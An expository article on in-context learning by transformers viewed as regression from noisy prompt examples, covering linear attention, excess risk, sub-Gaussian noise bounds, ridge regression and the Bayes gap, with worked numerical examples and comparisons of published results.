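# In-context learning as statistical regression: how transformers predict from noisy examples in a prompt, and what has been proved about their error

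## What does it mean to learn a function from examples in a prompt?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained language model to perform a new task from a few worked examples in its input, with no change to the model's weights. A prompt might read "sea → mer, bread → pain, house →", and a capable model continues with "maison", even though the prompt contains no instruction to translate. Brown, Mann and colleagues popularized the term in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model. They tested it on more than two dozen language datasets, typically with 10 to 100 examples in the prompt. Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples, and larger models gained more from them.

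GPT-3 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. It is hard to study what such a network does with its examples in natural language, because the training text may already contain the task. GPT-3 might learn something from three word pairs, or it might only recognise which of its existing skills applies. Brown and colleagues deliberately used the term "in-context learning" for either possibility. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) instead studied numerical functions that the experimenter draws at random. For these functions, researchers know both the right answer and the best method for finding it.

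### Regression inside a forward pass

Suppose a prompt has the form

x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_N, y_N, x_query,

where each x_i is a list of d numbers and y_i = f(x_i) + z_i. The function f is the task. It stays the same throughout one prompt, and the model has no access to it except through the pairs. The z_i are random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The N pairs are the demonstrations, the last input is the query, and the model should output a number close to f(x_query).

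Without the transformer, this is a textbook regression problem. For example, if d = 1 and f(x) = 2x, the prompt might contain the noisy demonstrations (1, 2.3) and (2, 3.9) and the query 3. The least-squares slope w minimises the sum of squared errors, Σ(y_i − w·x_i)². In one dimension it is w = Σx_i·y_i / Σx_i² = 10.1/5 = 2.02, so the prediction is 6.06, compared with the true value of 6.

Unlike a statistics package, which stores the slope as a parameter and adjusts it to the data, a transformer has frozen weights at test time. It turns the prompt into a prediction in a single forward pass, which is one run of the computation from input to output, so any fitting has to happen in the intermediate numbers of that run. In *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) stress that the pairs are demonstrations and not training examples, since they arrive after the weights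 have stopped changing. They want a single transformer with fixed weights to predict well for every f in a broad class, without being told which f produced the prompt.

### Two levels of learning

Pretraining sets the weights, using sequences that each consist of a full prompt and the answer at its query. Different sequences generally come from different functions, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the squared error of the model's predictions small across all the sequences. Brown and colleagues describe pretraining as an outer loop and in-context learning as the inner loop that runs within each sequence.

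Once its weights are fixed, the network is what statisticians call an estimator, a rule that takes a data set and a query and returns a number. Pretraining chooses one estimator from those the architecture can represent, and the demonstrations in the prompt are its data. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) observe in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that ordinary least squares is also an in-context learner in this sense. However, a person wrote down least squares, whereas pretraining finds the transformer's procedure by solving an optimisation problem over random prompts.

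Pretraining tasks and prompt examples cannot replace each other. According to Seo and Kim (2026), in *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity*, more pretraining tasks make it easier to select a good procedure, but information about a new function still comes only from the examples in its own prompt. If a model pretrained on a billion functions is given ten noisy points from a new one, those ten points are its only data about that function. Pretraining can teach the model which functions are likely, which may help a great deal, but it cannot add observations of the new one.

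### The prompt as a matrix

A transformer needs the prompt as an array of numbers. Zhang and colleagues use one column per example, with the input on top and the label underneath. The last column holds the query, with a 0 where its label would go. For the prompt above, the top row is 1, 2, 3 and the bottom row is 2.3, 3.9, 0. In general, for N examples with d-dimensional inputs, the matrix E has d + 1 rows and N + 1 columns.

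An attention layer lets the columns exchange information. For a given column e_j it proceeds in three steps.

1. It scores every column e_i against e_j with the inner product of W^K e_i and W^Q e_j, divided by a constant ρ. The matrices W^K and W^Q, the "key" and "query" matrices, are part of the weights. (The second name has nothing to do with x_query.)
2. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The softmax function does this by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.
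3. It multiplies every column by further weight matrices, averages the results with those weights, and adds the average to e_j.

Linear attention drops the second step and uses the raw scores as weights. With the matrices merged in pairs, the layer becomes

E + W^PV · E · (Eᵀ · W^KQ · E) / N,

and the model's prediction is the bottom-right entry of the output, where the 0 stood. The simplification makes exact calculation possible. Let W^PV pass on only the labels and let W^KQ compare inputs by their plain inner product. The prediction is then

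ŷ = (1/N) · Σ y_i · ⟨x_i, x_query⟩.

On the running example this gives (2.3·1·3 + 3.9·2·3)/2 = 15.15, which is far from 6. Least squares uses the same sum but also divides by the average of x_i², which is 2.5 here, giving 15.15/2.5 = 6.06 as before. In d dimensions, this division becomes multiplication by the inverse of a d-by-d matrix. A fixed W^KQ can hold a typical value of the inverse but cannot recompute it for each prompt, so a single linear layer can only approximate least squares.

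A feed-forward layer works on each column separately, so it moves nothing between examples, but it can compute nonlinear features of an input. It multiplies the column by a matrix, replaces the negative entries with zero, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the original column. A full transformer alternates attention and feed-forward layers L times, and each attention layer usually has several attention operations ("heads") in parallel. Constructions such as the one by Li and colleagues also add spare rows to the input matrix to hold intermediate results.

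These details vary a lot between theorems. Li and colleagues replace the softmax with a logistic function on each entry. In *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners* (2024), Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki use a deep feed-forward network followed by a single linear attention layer. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), Wakayama and Suzuki prove their error bound for attention that gives every demonstration equal weight. All of these models are called transformers, but a result for one may not hold for another.

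Experiments mostly use the decoder-only design of GPT models, in which the output at each position cannot depend on later positions. The output at x₅ therefore uses four demonstrations, and the output at x₆ uses five. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) note in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that one forward pass solves a series of regressions with the same f and a growing data set.

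### Risk and excess risk

The usual measure of success is the risk, the expected squared error in predicting the noisy label at the query:

Risk = E[(ŷ − y_query)²], where y_query = f(x_query) + z.

No method can predict z, since the query's noise is independent of everything in the prompt. Expanding the square gives E[(ŷ − f(x_query))²], plus σ², plus a cross term, and the cross term vanishes because z has mean zero. The first part is the excess risk. Hence

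Risk = excess risk + σ².

In the running example, the least squares estimate of the slope has error variance σ²/5. The query 3 multiplies this variance by 9, so the excess risk for these inputs is 1.8σ². Adding the noise variance σ² gives a risk of 2.8σ². Seo and Kim use the same identity to show why pretraining can work with noisy answers. The noise adds the same constant to the risk of every fixed predictor, so it does not change their ranking.

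Papers define excess risk by subtracting different baselines from the risk. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the smallest risk that any model in its class can reach, where the class is a restricted form of single-layer linear attention. That minimum includes σ² and a positive term for what such a layer cannot recover from a finite prompt, so a model with zero excess risk in this sense still has a gap between ŷ and f(x_query). Below, excess risk means risk minus σ² unless otherwise stated.

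### The experiment with noiseless linear functions

Garg and colleagues began with a simple class, linear functions f(x) = w·x in 20 dimensions, without noise. For every prompt they drew a new weight vector w and new inputs, all from a standard Gaussian distribution. They used a small GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, and trained it from random initial weights on these prompts alone, without any text. Training ran for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each and took about seven hours on one graphics card. It began with easier prompts whose inputs varied in only five dimensions.

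They compared the result with three standard methods. The first, least squares, is optimal here. When there are fewer than 20 demonstrations, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and least squares picks the shortest. The second method averages the labels of the inputs nearest to the query. The third estimates w by averaging the products y_i·x_i, the same calculation that gave 15.15 above. It is more accurate when there are many inputs and they have variance one.

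The error measure was the squared error divided by 20, so a model that always answers zero scores 1. At every prompt length tested, the transformer's error was close to that of least squares and far below that of the other two methods. With 20 demonstrations, least squares recovers w exactly, so its error drops to 0. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 with 40.

The network was not simply looking up functions stored during training. It was trained on 32 million weight vectors, and Garg and colleagues calculated that predicting with the best match among them would still leave an error of about 0.2. They also trained a network on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors. The best match would then leave an error of about 0.5, yet this network came close to the original network's accuracy. To rule out a variant of nearest neighbours, they restricted all the demonstrations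 to one orthant, a region where each coordinate keeps a fixed sign, while the query almost always fell in another. The error rose to 0.062 with 20 demonstrations and 0.004 with 40, still much lower than a nearest-neighbour method would achieve.

The network's procedure agrees with least squares on the kind of input it was trained on, but not on all inputs. Tripling the size of the inputs raised the error with 40 demonstrations from 0.0006 to 0.58, where exact least squares would still score 0. Halving the inputs raised the error only to 0.013.

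### A formal definition

Garg and colleagues counted a model as having learned a function class in context, up to ε, if its average error on random prompts is at most ε. Zhang and colleagues refined this by separating the error that a longer prompt removes from the error that it does not. Fix a distribution over the functions in a class and a distribution over inputs. A model in-context learns the class up to error η if, for every ε between 0 and 1, there is a prompt length N(ε) such that

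E[loss(ŷ, f(x_query))] ≤ η + ε whenever N ≥ N(ε).

The expectation runs over the function, the demonstrations and the query. More demonstrations can make ε as small as one likes, while η stays.

For a single layer of linear attention, Zhang and colleagues worked out a value of η. They pretrained on noiseless linear functions, with infinitely many prompts of N₀ demonstrations each, and obtained

η = (1 + 2d + d²κ) · tr(Λ) / N₀².

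Here Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, tr(Λ) is the sum of their variances, and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Λ. With 20-dimensional standard Gaussian inputs, the upper bound is 8,820/N₀². For N₀ = 1,000 that is about 0.009, which is negligible next to the error of 20 (this time not divided by d) of a model that always answers zero. For N₀ = 40 it is 5.5. The true error may be smaller, but a layer pretrained on short prompts keeps some error however many demonstrations it later receives.

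The definition is weaker than it may look because it averages over functions. A model can satisfy it and still fail badly on a rare function, whereas Li and colleagues bound the error for each f in their class. The definition also depends entirely on the chosen distribution, so a guarantee of in-context learning means little until one knows how varied the functions are. In Seo and Kim's extreme case, the only task is the function that is zero everywhere, and a model that ignores its prompt and outputs 0 is perfect.

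### Where the error comes from

Most of the theory splits the excess risk into three parts with different remedies. The first comes from the architecture, because a network of a given size and depth may be unable to compute the best estimator, however much it is trained. The second comes from finite pretraining, which may produce the wrong weights. The third comes from the prompt, because no method can fully determine f from N noisy examples.

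Kim and colleagues handle the second part by treating each whole pretraining sequence as a single data point. Choosing the weights is then an ordinary learning problem with T data points, and its error is roughly the complexity of the class of networks divided by T. Their bound includes the error from the prompt in the approximation term, because even the best network in the class sees only a finite prompt. Seo and Kim list the prompt error separately and add a fourth term for optimisation, the amount by which training falls short of the best fit to its own data. *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning* (2026) keeps this kind of division, separating the error of an ideal algorithm, the transformer's error in imitating that algorithm, and the statistical error of pretraining, part of which comes from label noise.

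These are upper bounds, so the terms need not add up to the actual error. Wakayama and Suzuki start from an exact equation, in which the excess risk equals the Bayes gap (the mean squared distance between the model and the best possible predictor) plus the error of that best predictor. The best predictor's error does not depend on the model, and only more demonstrations reduce it.

The experiment by Garg and colleagues shows both quantities. With 10 demonstrations in 20 dimensions, the prompt leaves half of w undetermined, and even least squares has an expected error of 0.5. Nearly all of the transformer's error at that length therefore comes from the limited information in the prompt. With 40 demonstrations, least squares makes no error, so the remaining 0.0006 comes from the network. That number alone is not enough to tell how much of the error is due to architecture and how much to training,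 but Garg and colleagues found that larger networks had lower error, so capacity accounts for at least some of it.

### Notation

N is the number of demonstrations at test time, and N₀ is the number per prompt during pretraining. T is the number of pretraining sequences, and K is the number of distinct tasks among them, so T = K when every sequence has its own task. The inputs have d dimensions, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the transformer has L layers.

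The original papers use the same letters for different quantities. Raventós and colleagues use N for the number of training steps, while Kim and colleagues use it for the number of learned features. Wakayama and Suzuki use T for the number of task families. The table gives each paper's notation for the four counts. Li and colleagues construct their weights by hand, so they have no pretraining counts.

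| Work | N here | N₀ here | T here | K here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | M | N | B (infinite) | B (infinite) |
| Wu and colleagues | M | N | T | T |
| Raventós and colleagues | up to K | up to K | N × batch size | M |
| Kim and colleagues | n | n | T | T |
| Wakayama and Suzuki | k | up to p | N | N |
| Seo and Kim | n | n | Γ | Γ |
| Li and colleagues | N | none | none | none |

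## How does label noise enter the analysis, and why assume it is sub-Gaussian?

The noise z can appear in three places: the demonstrations, the pretraining targets, and the output against which researchers score the prediction. Papers differ in where they put it, and this changes its effect on the risk.

### Noise in demonstrations, targets and scores

Noise in the demonstrations makes f harder to identify. The cost is easy to compute for any prediction of the form ŷ = Σ a_i·y_i, where the weights a_i depend only on the inputs. Least squares has this form, and so does the simple linear attention layer described above. Averaged over the noise, the squared distance between ŷ and f(x_query) is

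(Σ a_i·f(x_i) − f(x_query))² + σ²·Σ a_i².

The first term is the error that would remain without noise, and the second is the error that noise adds. In the running example, least squares uses the weights 0.6 and 1.2, whose squares add up to 1.8, which gives the excess risk of 1.8σ² found earlier. With more demonstrations, the weights are usually smaller and the individual errors partly cancel.

Demonstration noise also changes which estimator is best. Wu and colleagues solved for the best weights of a single linear attention layer, assuming that each coefficient of the linear function has variance ψ². For standard Gaussian inputs, the best layer averages y_i·x_i over the demonstrations, multiplies the average by N/(N + d + 1 + σ²/ψ²), and takes the inner product with the query. It therefore shrinks its predictions more towards zero when the labels are noisier. With 20 dimensions, 40 demonstrations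 and ψ = 1, their formula gives an excess risk of 6.9 without noise, 7.1 with σ² = 1, and 10.1 with σ² = 20, where the noise has the same variance as the function's output. A model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 20.

The layer learns this extra shrinkage only if its pretraining prompts are noisy. Zhang and colleagues pretrained without noise, so their layer uses the factor N₀/(N₀ + d + 1) however noisy the test prompt is. By their error formula, their layer pretrained on 40 demonstrations has an excess risk of 11.2 in the noisiest case above, compared with 10.1 for the layer with the extra shrinkage.

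Noise in the pretraining targets leaves the ranking of fixed predictors unchanged, as noted above, but with finitely many pretraining sequences it still does some harm. Write g_t for the true value at the query of sequence t, z_t for the noise in the target and ŷ_t for the prediction. The pretraining loss is then

(1/T)·Σ (g_t − ŷ_t)² + (2/T)·Σ z_t·(g_t − ŷ_t) + (1/T)·Σ z_t².

The last sum does not depend on the weights. The middle sum averages to zero for any weights fixed in advance, but training chooses the weights using the noisy targets. Training can therefore lower the loss by making ŷ_t follow z_t, which is overfitting.

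Increasing the number of pretraining sequences, T, reduces this effect. In the bound by Kim and colleagues, the error from finite pretraining is proportional to (B² + σ²)/T, where B is the largest value the functions can take. The corresponding term in the bound by Wu and colleagues contains the factor ψ²·tr(Λ) + σ², which is the variance of a label. In the 20-dimensional example, noise with σ² = 1 raises that factor from 20 to 21. This term also shrinks as T grows, but the error from noisy demonstrations remains even after infinite pretraining.

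*Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2026) avoids the issue by using exact answers as targets.

Noise in the scored output only adds an unavoidable σ² to the risk, but this matters when comparing papers. *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning* measures error against the noisy label, while *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) measures it against f(x_query). If σ² = 1 and a model has an excess risk of 0.05, its error is 1.05 on the first measure and 0.05 on the second. Halving the excess risk then reduces the error by about 2 percent on the first measure and 50 percent on the second.

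### The definition and the tail bound

So far only the variance of the noise has mattered. Many proofs also need to know how often the noise is very large. Li and colleagues assume that it has mean zero and satisfies

E[exp(tz)] ≤ exp(σ²t²/2) for every real number t.

This is the definition of sub-Gaussian noise with parameter σ. Gaussian noise with variance σ² satisfies it with equality. The condition is standard in statistics, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) covers it in the first chapter, before linear regression.

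The exponential gives great weight to large values of z, so a limit on its average is also a limit on how often such values occur. For a positive threshold u and any t > 0, z is at least u exactly when exp(tz) is at least exp(tu). Markov's inequality bounds the probability that a positive quantity exceeds a threshold by its average divided by the threshold. Hence

P(z ≥ u) ≤ exp(−tu)·E[exp(tz)] ≤ exp(σ²t²/2 − tu).

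This holds for every positive t, and t = u/σ² makes the right-hand side smallest. The same argument applies to −z, and adding the two probabilities gives the tail bound

P(|z| ≥ u) ≤ 2·exp(−u²/(2σ²)).

Any bounded noise with mean zero is sub-Gaussian. If z always lies between −b and b, the curve exp(tz) lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints. Because z has mean zero, averaging gives E[exp(tz)] ≤ (exp(tb) + exp(−tb))/2. Comparing the power series term by term shows that the right side is at most exp(b²t²/2), so z is sub-Gaussian with parameter b.

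The variance of the noise is at most σ², where σ is the sub-Gaussian parameter, but it can be much smaller. For example, noise that is zero 99 percent of the time and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability has variance 0.01, yet the smallest σ² that satisfies the definition is about 0.094. A theorem stated for sub-Gaussian noise then uses a value more than nine times the actual variance.

Laplace noise is not sub-Gaussian. Its density falls like exp(−|z|/b), so for t ≥ 1/b the factor exp(tz) grows at least as fast as the density shrinks, and the average of exp(tz) is infinite. Student t noise has heavier tails, which fall like a power of z, so this average is infinite for every t except zero. With one degree of freedom, it is the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean and is the counterexample in *Four lectures on probabilistic methods for data science* (2016). With more than two degrees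 of freedom, its variance is finite.

The table compares these distributions, each scaled to variance 1. The two bounds come from the tail bound above and Chebyshev's inequality, P(|z| ≥ u) ≤ Var(z)/u², which uses only the variance.

| Noise | Probability of exceeding 4 in size | Probability of exceeding 10 in size |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.00006 | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ |
| Laplace | 0.0035 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
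| Student t, three degrees of freedom | 0.0062 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Bound for sub-Gaussian noise with σ = 1 | 0.0007 | 4 × 10⁻²² |
| Chebyshev's bound for variance 1 | 0.0625 | 0.01 |

### Controlling the noise for every feature at once

The tail bound becomes important when a regression has many features. Suppose that f(x) = Σ ρ*_j·φ_j(x), where φ_1, …, φ_m are known functions of the input and the coefficients ρ*_j are unknown. For any candidate coefficients ρ_j, the average squared error on the demonstrations equals

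(1/N)·Σ_i (Σ_j (ρ_j − ρ*_j)·φ_j(x_i))² + (1/N)·Σ_i z_i² − 2·Σ_j (ρ_j − ρ*_j)·G_j,

where G_j = (1/N)·Σ_i z_i·φ_j(x_i).

G_j is the average of the noise times the jth feature. If it is large and positive, raising ρ_j above its true value lowers the error on the demonstrations, so the regression fits the noise. The absolute value of the last term is at most 2·max_j |G_j|·Σ_j |ρ_j − ρ*_j|. A bound on the largest |G_j| therefore limits this term for every candidate, including one chosen using the noisy labels. Li and colleagues use this step to analyse the Lasso procedure that their transformer imitates.

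We assume that the features never exceed 1 in size and that the noise terms are independent of the inputs and of each other. Proving the bound takes three steps.

1. Fix the inputs. G_j is then a sum of independent noise terms with weights φ_j(x_i)/N. The average of the exponential of an independent sum is the product of the separate averages, so G_j satisfies the sub-Gaussian definition with σ² multiplied by the sum of the squared weights. That sum is at most 1/N, so the parameter of G_j is at most σ/√N.
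2. The tail bound gives P(|G_j| ≥ u) ≤ 2·exp(−Nu²/(2σ²)) for each feature.
3. The probability that at least one of m events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). The chance that any |G_j| reaches u is therefore at most 2m·exp(−Nu²/(2σ²)).

Setting the last expression equal to δ and solving for u shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

max_j |G_j| ≤ σ·√(2·log(2m/δ)/N).

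If σ = 1, m = 500 features, N = 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, then 2m/δ is 100,000, its natural logarithm is 11.5, and the bound is √(23.0/1,000), or about 0.15. With probability at least 99 percent, all 500 averages are within this bound. A thousand times as many features would raise the bound only to 0.19.

With finite variance alone, Chebyshev's inequality gives P(|G_j| ≥ u) ≤ σ²/(Nu²). The union bound then leads to

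max_j |G_j| ≤ σ·√(m/(Nδ)),

which is √50, or about 7.1, for the same numbers. This is useless, since the noise in a single label has a standard deviation of only 1. Bringing the figure down to 0.15 by this route would take about 2.2 million demonstrations.

Li and colleagues write the sub-Gaussian bound as a constant times σ·√(log N/N), with a failure probability of order N⁻¹². Substituting δ = N⁻¹² turns log(2m/δ) into log(2m) + 12·log N. The two forms therefore agree only if the number of features, m, grows no faster than some fixed power of N.

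### Average error and high-probability guarantees

Part of the gap between 0.15 and 7.1 comes from the crude method of proof. For noise that is symmetric about zero, each sign is a coin flip that does not depend on the noise's size. Once the sizes are fixed, only the signs are random. They are bounded, so the sub-Gaussian argument applies to them even when the noise itself has heavy tails. Averaging over the sizes then gives

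E[max_j G_j²] ≤ 2σ²·(log(2m) + 1)/N.

For the numbers above, this is 0.016, whose square root is 0.13. So knowing only the variance is enough to bound the average squared size of the worst of 500 features, and the bound grows only logarithmically with the number of features. *Nemirovski's Inequalities Revisited* (2008) proves results of this kind for more general sums.

The bound is larger if it must hold with 99 percent probability rather than on average. By Markov's inequality, we divide 0.016 by 0.01 and take the square root, which gives a bound of about 1.3 on the largest |G_j|. This is much better than 7.1 but still eight times the sub-Gaussian figure.

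No cleverer proof could reach 0.15 from the variance alone. Suppose the noise in a label is zero except for a chance of 1 in 50,000, when it is about +224 or −224. Its variance is 1. A prompt of 1,000 demonstrations contains such a label with a probability of about 2 percent, and then a feature that always equals 1 has |G| of about 0.22. The 99 percent guarantee fails even for this one feature. (Being bounded, the noise is still sub-Gaussian, but with a parameter of about 47 instead of 1.)

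A rare, very large noise value affects the average squared error through its squared size times its probability, and the variance already accounts for that product. To guarantee a small error on a particular prompt with high probability, we need to know the size and the probability separately, because a 2 percent chance of a very large noise value and a 0.0002 percent chance of an even larger one can have the same variance.

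Zhang and colleagues derive an exact formula for the average error of their trained layer on noisy test prompts. The formula requires only that certain averages of the inputs and labels be finite. If the noise is independent of the inputs, this means it must have finite variance, so the formula covers Laplace noise and Student t noise with three degrees of freedom. For a noisy linear function, the noise in the demonstrations adds at most dσ²/N to the error.

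Li and colleagues instead average only over the query, and their bound holds with probability at least 1 − O(N⁻¹⁰) over the demonstrations. Chebyshev's inequality is too weak at that level of confidence. With δ = N⁻¹⁰, it bounds max_j |G_j| by σ·√m·N^4.5, which grows with every additional demonstration.

Strong guarantees are still possible with heavy tails, but they require an estimator other than the plain average. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) surveys alternatives such as the median of means, which splits the data into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of those averages.

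### What the main papers assume

Gaussian and bounded noise are both sub-Gaussian, so Li and colleagues make the weakest assumption among the papers that put noise in every prompt independently of the inputs. Ching, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, require bounded noise but let it depend on the input, as long as it has mean zero at each input. Labels may therefore be more reliable in some regions than in others.

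| Work | Noise in the demonstrations | Meaning of σ | Pretraining targets | Scored against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | sub-Gaussian | sub-Gaussian parameter | none (weights set by hand) | f(x_query) |
| Kim and colleagues | bounded by σ in size | largest possible size | noisy | f(x_query) |
| Ching and colleagues | between −1 and 1 | standard deviation | noisy | noisy label, then σ² subtracted |
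| Wu and colleagues | Gaussian | standard deviation | noisy | noisy label |
| Zhang and colleagues | none in pretraining; finite variance suffices at test | not used for noise | exact | label of the test prompt, noisy or exact |

The papers define σ differently, so their bounds have to be interpreted differently. If the noise is a Gaussian cut off at five standard deviations, Kim and colleagues' σ² is about 25 times the variance, which makes their pretraining term correspondingly larger.

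Kim and colleagues assume bounded noise for their main result, although it concerns average error, for which a finite variance might seem enough. They need this assumption because their proof measures the complexity of a class of networks by its covering number, treating two networks as close only if their outputs nearly agree on every possible prompt. Linear attention multiplies by the labels, so if the labels are unbounded, even a tiny difference in the weights can produce an arbitrarily large difference in the output on some prompt, and the covering number becomes infinite. They describe the restriction as a technicality that a more careful analysis could remove. Their lower bound, which limits what any method can achieve, assumes Gaussian noise instead, so their upper and lower bounds match in rate but apply to different noise distributions.

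## What is the best possible prediction from noisy examples?

Least squares uses only the demonstrations in the prompt. A transformer can also use what it learned in pretraining about which functions are common and how noisy their labels tend to be. A fair benchmark should therefore use both the distribution of tasks, which statisticians call the prior, and the distribution of the noise.

### The posterior mean

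Fix one prompt P. Many functions could have produced it, and Bayes' rule says how probable each one is: multiply its prior probability by the probability of the observed labels under that function, then rescale so that the results add up to one. This gives the posterior distribution. Let m(P) be the average of f(x_query) under the posterior. For any prediction ŷ,

E[(ŷ − f(x_query))² | P] = (ŷ − m(P))² + Var(f(x_query) | P).

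The variance does not depend on ŷ, so the posterior mean ŷ = m(P) minimizes the error. This holds for every prompt, so no predictor has a smaller average squared error over all prompts.

As Wakayama and Suzuki point out, the posterior mean is also the target of pretraining. The pretraining loss estimates the same average error, plus a constant due to the noise. With unlimited data and a large enough network, minimising this loss would produce the posterior mean without anyone having to write down the prior.

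The posterior mean does not have to match any plausible function. If slopes of −1 and +1 are equally probable given the prompt, it predicts zero everywhere, because one large error adds more to the total squared error than two errors half its size.

### Ridge regression

For most priors the posterior mean has no simple formula, but it does for linear functions f(x) = w·x with Gaussian coefficients and Gaussian noise. Let each coefficient have mean zero and variance ψ². The posterior density of w is then proportional to

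exp(−Σ(y_i − w·x_i)²/(2σ²) − |w|²/(2ψ²)).

The exponent is quadratic in w, so the posterior is itself Gaussian, and its mean is the w with the highest density. Multiplying the exponent by −2σ² shows that this w minimises

Σ(y_i − w·x_i)² + (σ²/ψ²)·|w|².

This is ridge regression with penalty σ²/ψ². If X is the matrix whose rows are the inputs and y is the list of labels, the solution is

ŵ = (XᵀX + (σ²/ψ²)·I)⁻¹·Xᵀy.

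The penalty is large when labels are noisy or when coefficients are usually small. As the noise goes to zero, the penalty vanishes and ridge becomes least squares, which picks the shortest weight vector when several fit perfectly.

If the noise is not Gaussian, the posterior mean is generally no longer linear in the labels, and it can have lower average error than ridge regression, for instance by giving outliers less weight. Ridge with the same penalty is still the best predictor that is linear in the labels, because the average error of such a predictor depends on the noise only through its variance.

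### An example with two demonstrations

For the demonstrations (1, 1.5) and (2, 1.0), with σ = ψ = 1, Σx_i² = 5 and Σx_i·y_i = 3.5. Least squares gives a slope of 3.5/5 = 0.70, and ridge gives 3.5/(5 + 1) = 0.583. At the query x = 3, least squares predicts 2.10 and ridge predicts 1.75.

Moving the estimate away from the best fit helps because large estimates are usually too large. For these inputs, the least squares slope is the true slope plus an independent error of variance 1/5. Over many tasks, the true slopes have variance 1, while the estimates have variance 1.2. A task with a high estimate tends to have a high slope and noise that pushed the estimate up. Among tasks whose estimate is 0.70, the average true slope is 0.70/1.2 = 0.583.

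The average squared error of the slope is 0.2 for least squares and 1/6, or about 0.167, for ridge. For a particular slope w, the error of ridge is

w²/36 + 0.139.

The first term is the error added by shrinking the estimate, and the second is the remaining effect of the noise. Ridge does better than least squares whenever w lies between −1.48 and 1.48, which covers about 86 percent of tasks under this prior. Its advantage gets smaller with more data. With 40 demonstrations, half at x = 1 and half at x = 2, the average error is 0.0100 for least squares and 0.0099 for ridge.

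The difference can be much larger in higher dimensions. The table gives average excess risks for 20-dimensional standard Gaussian inputs, 40 demonstrations and ψ = 1. The ridge values come from a standard random-matrix approximation, and the attention-layer values are those found earlier.

| Predictor | σ² = 1 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge with penalty σ²/ψ² | 0.95 | 8.4 |
| Least squares | 1.05 | 21.1 |
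| Best single linear attention layer | 7.1 | 10.1 |
| Always zero | 20 | 20 |

With σ² = 20, least squares is worse than ignoring the prompt. Wu and colleagues describe the error of ridge in this noisy regime, where the signal has at most about the same variance as the noise. Up to constant factors, each direction of the input contributes the smaller of two errors: σ²/N, from estimating its coefficient, and ψ² times the input's variance in that direction, from ignoring it.

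Wu and colleagues also prove that in this regime the best linear attention layer's error is within a constant factor of ridge's, as long as test prompts are about as long as pretraining prompts. The table shows why the noise condition matters: the layer's error is about 20 percent higher than ridge's when σ² = 20, but more than seven times ridge's when σ² = 1.

### Bayes gap and posterior variance

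The formula for a single prompt also leads to a proof of the identity mentioned earlier, which splits the average error of any model into two parts. Write the error as

ŷ − f(x_query) = (ŷ − m(P)) + (m(P) − f(x_query))

and square it. The cross term is 2·(ŷ − m(P))·(m(P) − f(x_query)). Once the prompt is fixed, the first bracket is a constant and the second averages to zero, by the definition of m(P). The cross term therefore vanishes, and averaging over prompts leaves

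excess risk = E[(ŷ − m(P))²] + E[Var(f(x_query) | P)].

The first part is the Bayes gap and the second is the posterior variance. Wakayama and Suzuki state the identity for bounded functions and average it over all prompt lengths up to a maximum, but the argument is the same. The argument holds for any architecture.

We can check this using least squares in the example above. The posterior variance of the slope is 1/6. The least squares and ridge slopes differ by a sixth of the least squares slope. The average square of the least squares slope is 1.2, so the Bayes gap is 1.2/36 = 1/30. The posterior variance and the Bayes gap add up to 0.2, which is the expected squared error of the least squares slope.

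More pretraining can reduce only the Bayes gap. For their simplified transformer, Wakayama and Suzuki give an upper bound on this gap that shrinks with more and longer pretraining sequences. But pretraining cannot remove the part of the gap that comes from the architecture. In the table, even the best linear attention layer has a Bayes gap of about 6.2 when σ² = 1.

Only more demonstrations can reduce the posterior variance, and on average an extra one never increases it. In the example, a third demonstration at x = 1 would lower the variance from 1/6 to 1/7. But extra demonstrations can increase the Bayes gap if they make the prompt longer than the prompts used in pretraining.

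Wakayama and Suzuki measured both parts of the error in an experiment with three families of functions of five inputs: linear functions, and two kinds that first transform each input nonlinearly. They chose these families so that they could calculate the posterior mean exactly. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and one demonstration, a trained transformer had a mean squared error of 19.15, against 18.03 for the posterior mean, so perfect pretraining would have removed only 6 percent of the error. Most of the rest came from not knowing the family, since a Bayesian predictor given the family had an error of 4.06. After five demonstrations, the transformer's error was 0.156 and the posterior mean's was 0.109, so the Bayes gap was about 30 percent of a much smaller error.

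### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

The posterior mean is optimal on average over the prior, but it can be worse than other predictors on a single task. In the one-dimensional example, ridge has an error of 0.83 on a task with slope 5, four times that of least squares, and its error grows without limit as the slope gets steeper.

A minimax guarantee instead bounds the error for the worst function in a class. In the example, least squares is minimax over all slopes, because its error is 0.2 whatever the slope and no method has a lower worst-case error. This lower bound holds because any method's worst-case error is at least its average error under any prior. Under a Gaussian prior with variance ψ², the average error is at least 1/(5 + 1/ψ²), which approaches 0.2 as ψ grows. The guarantee comes with a higher error on typical tasks, here 0.2 instead of 0.167. For classes of smooth functions,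 where exact values are too hard to compute, theorems give the rate at which the worst-case error falls with N.

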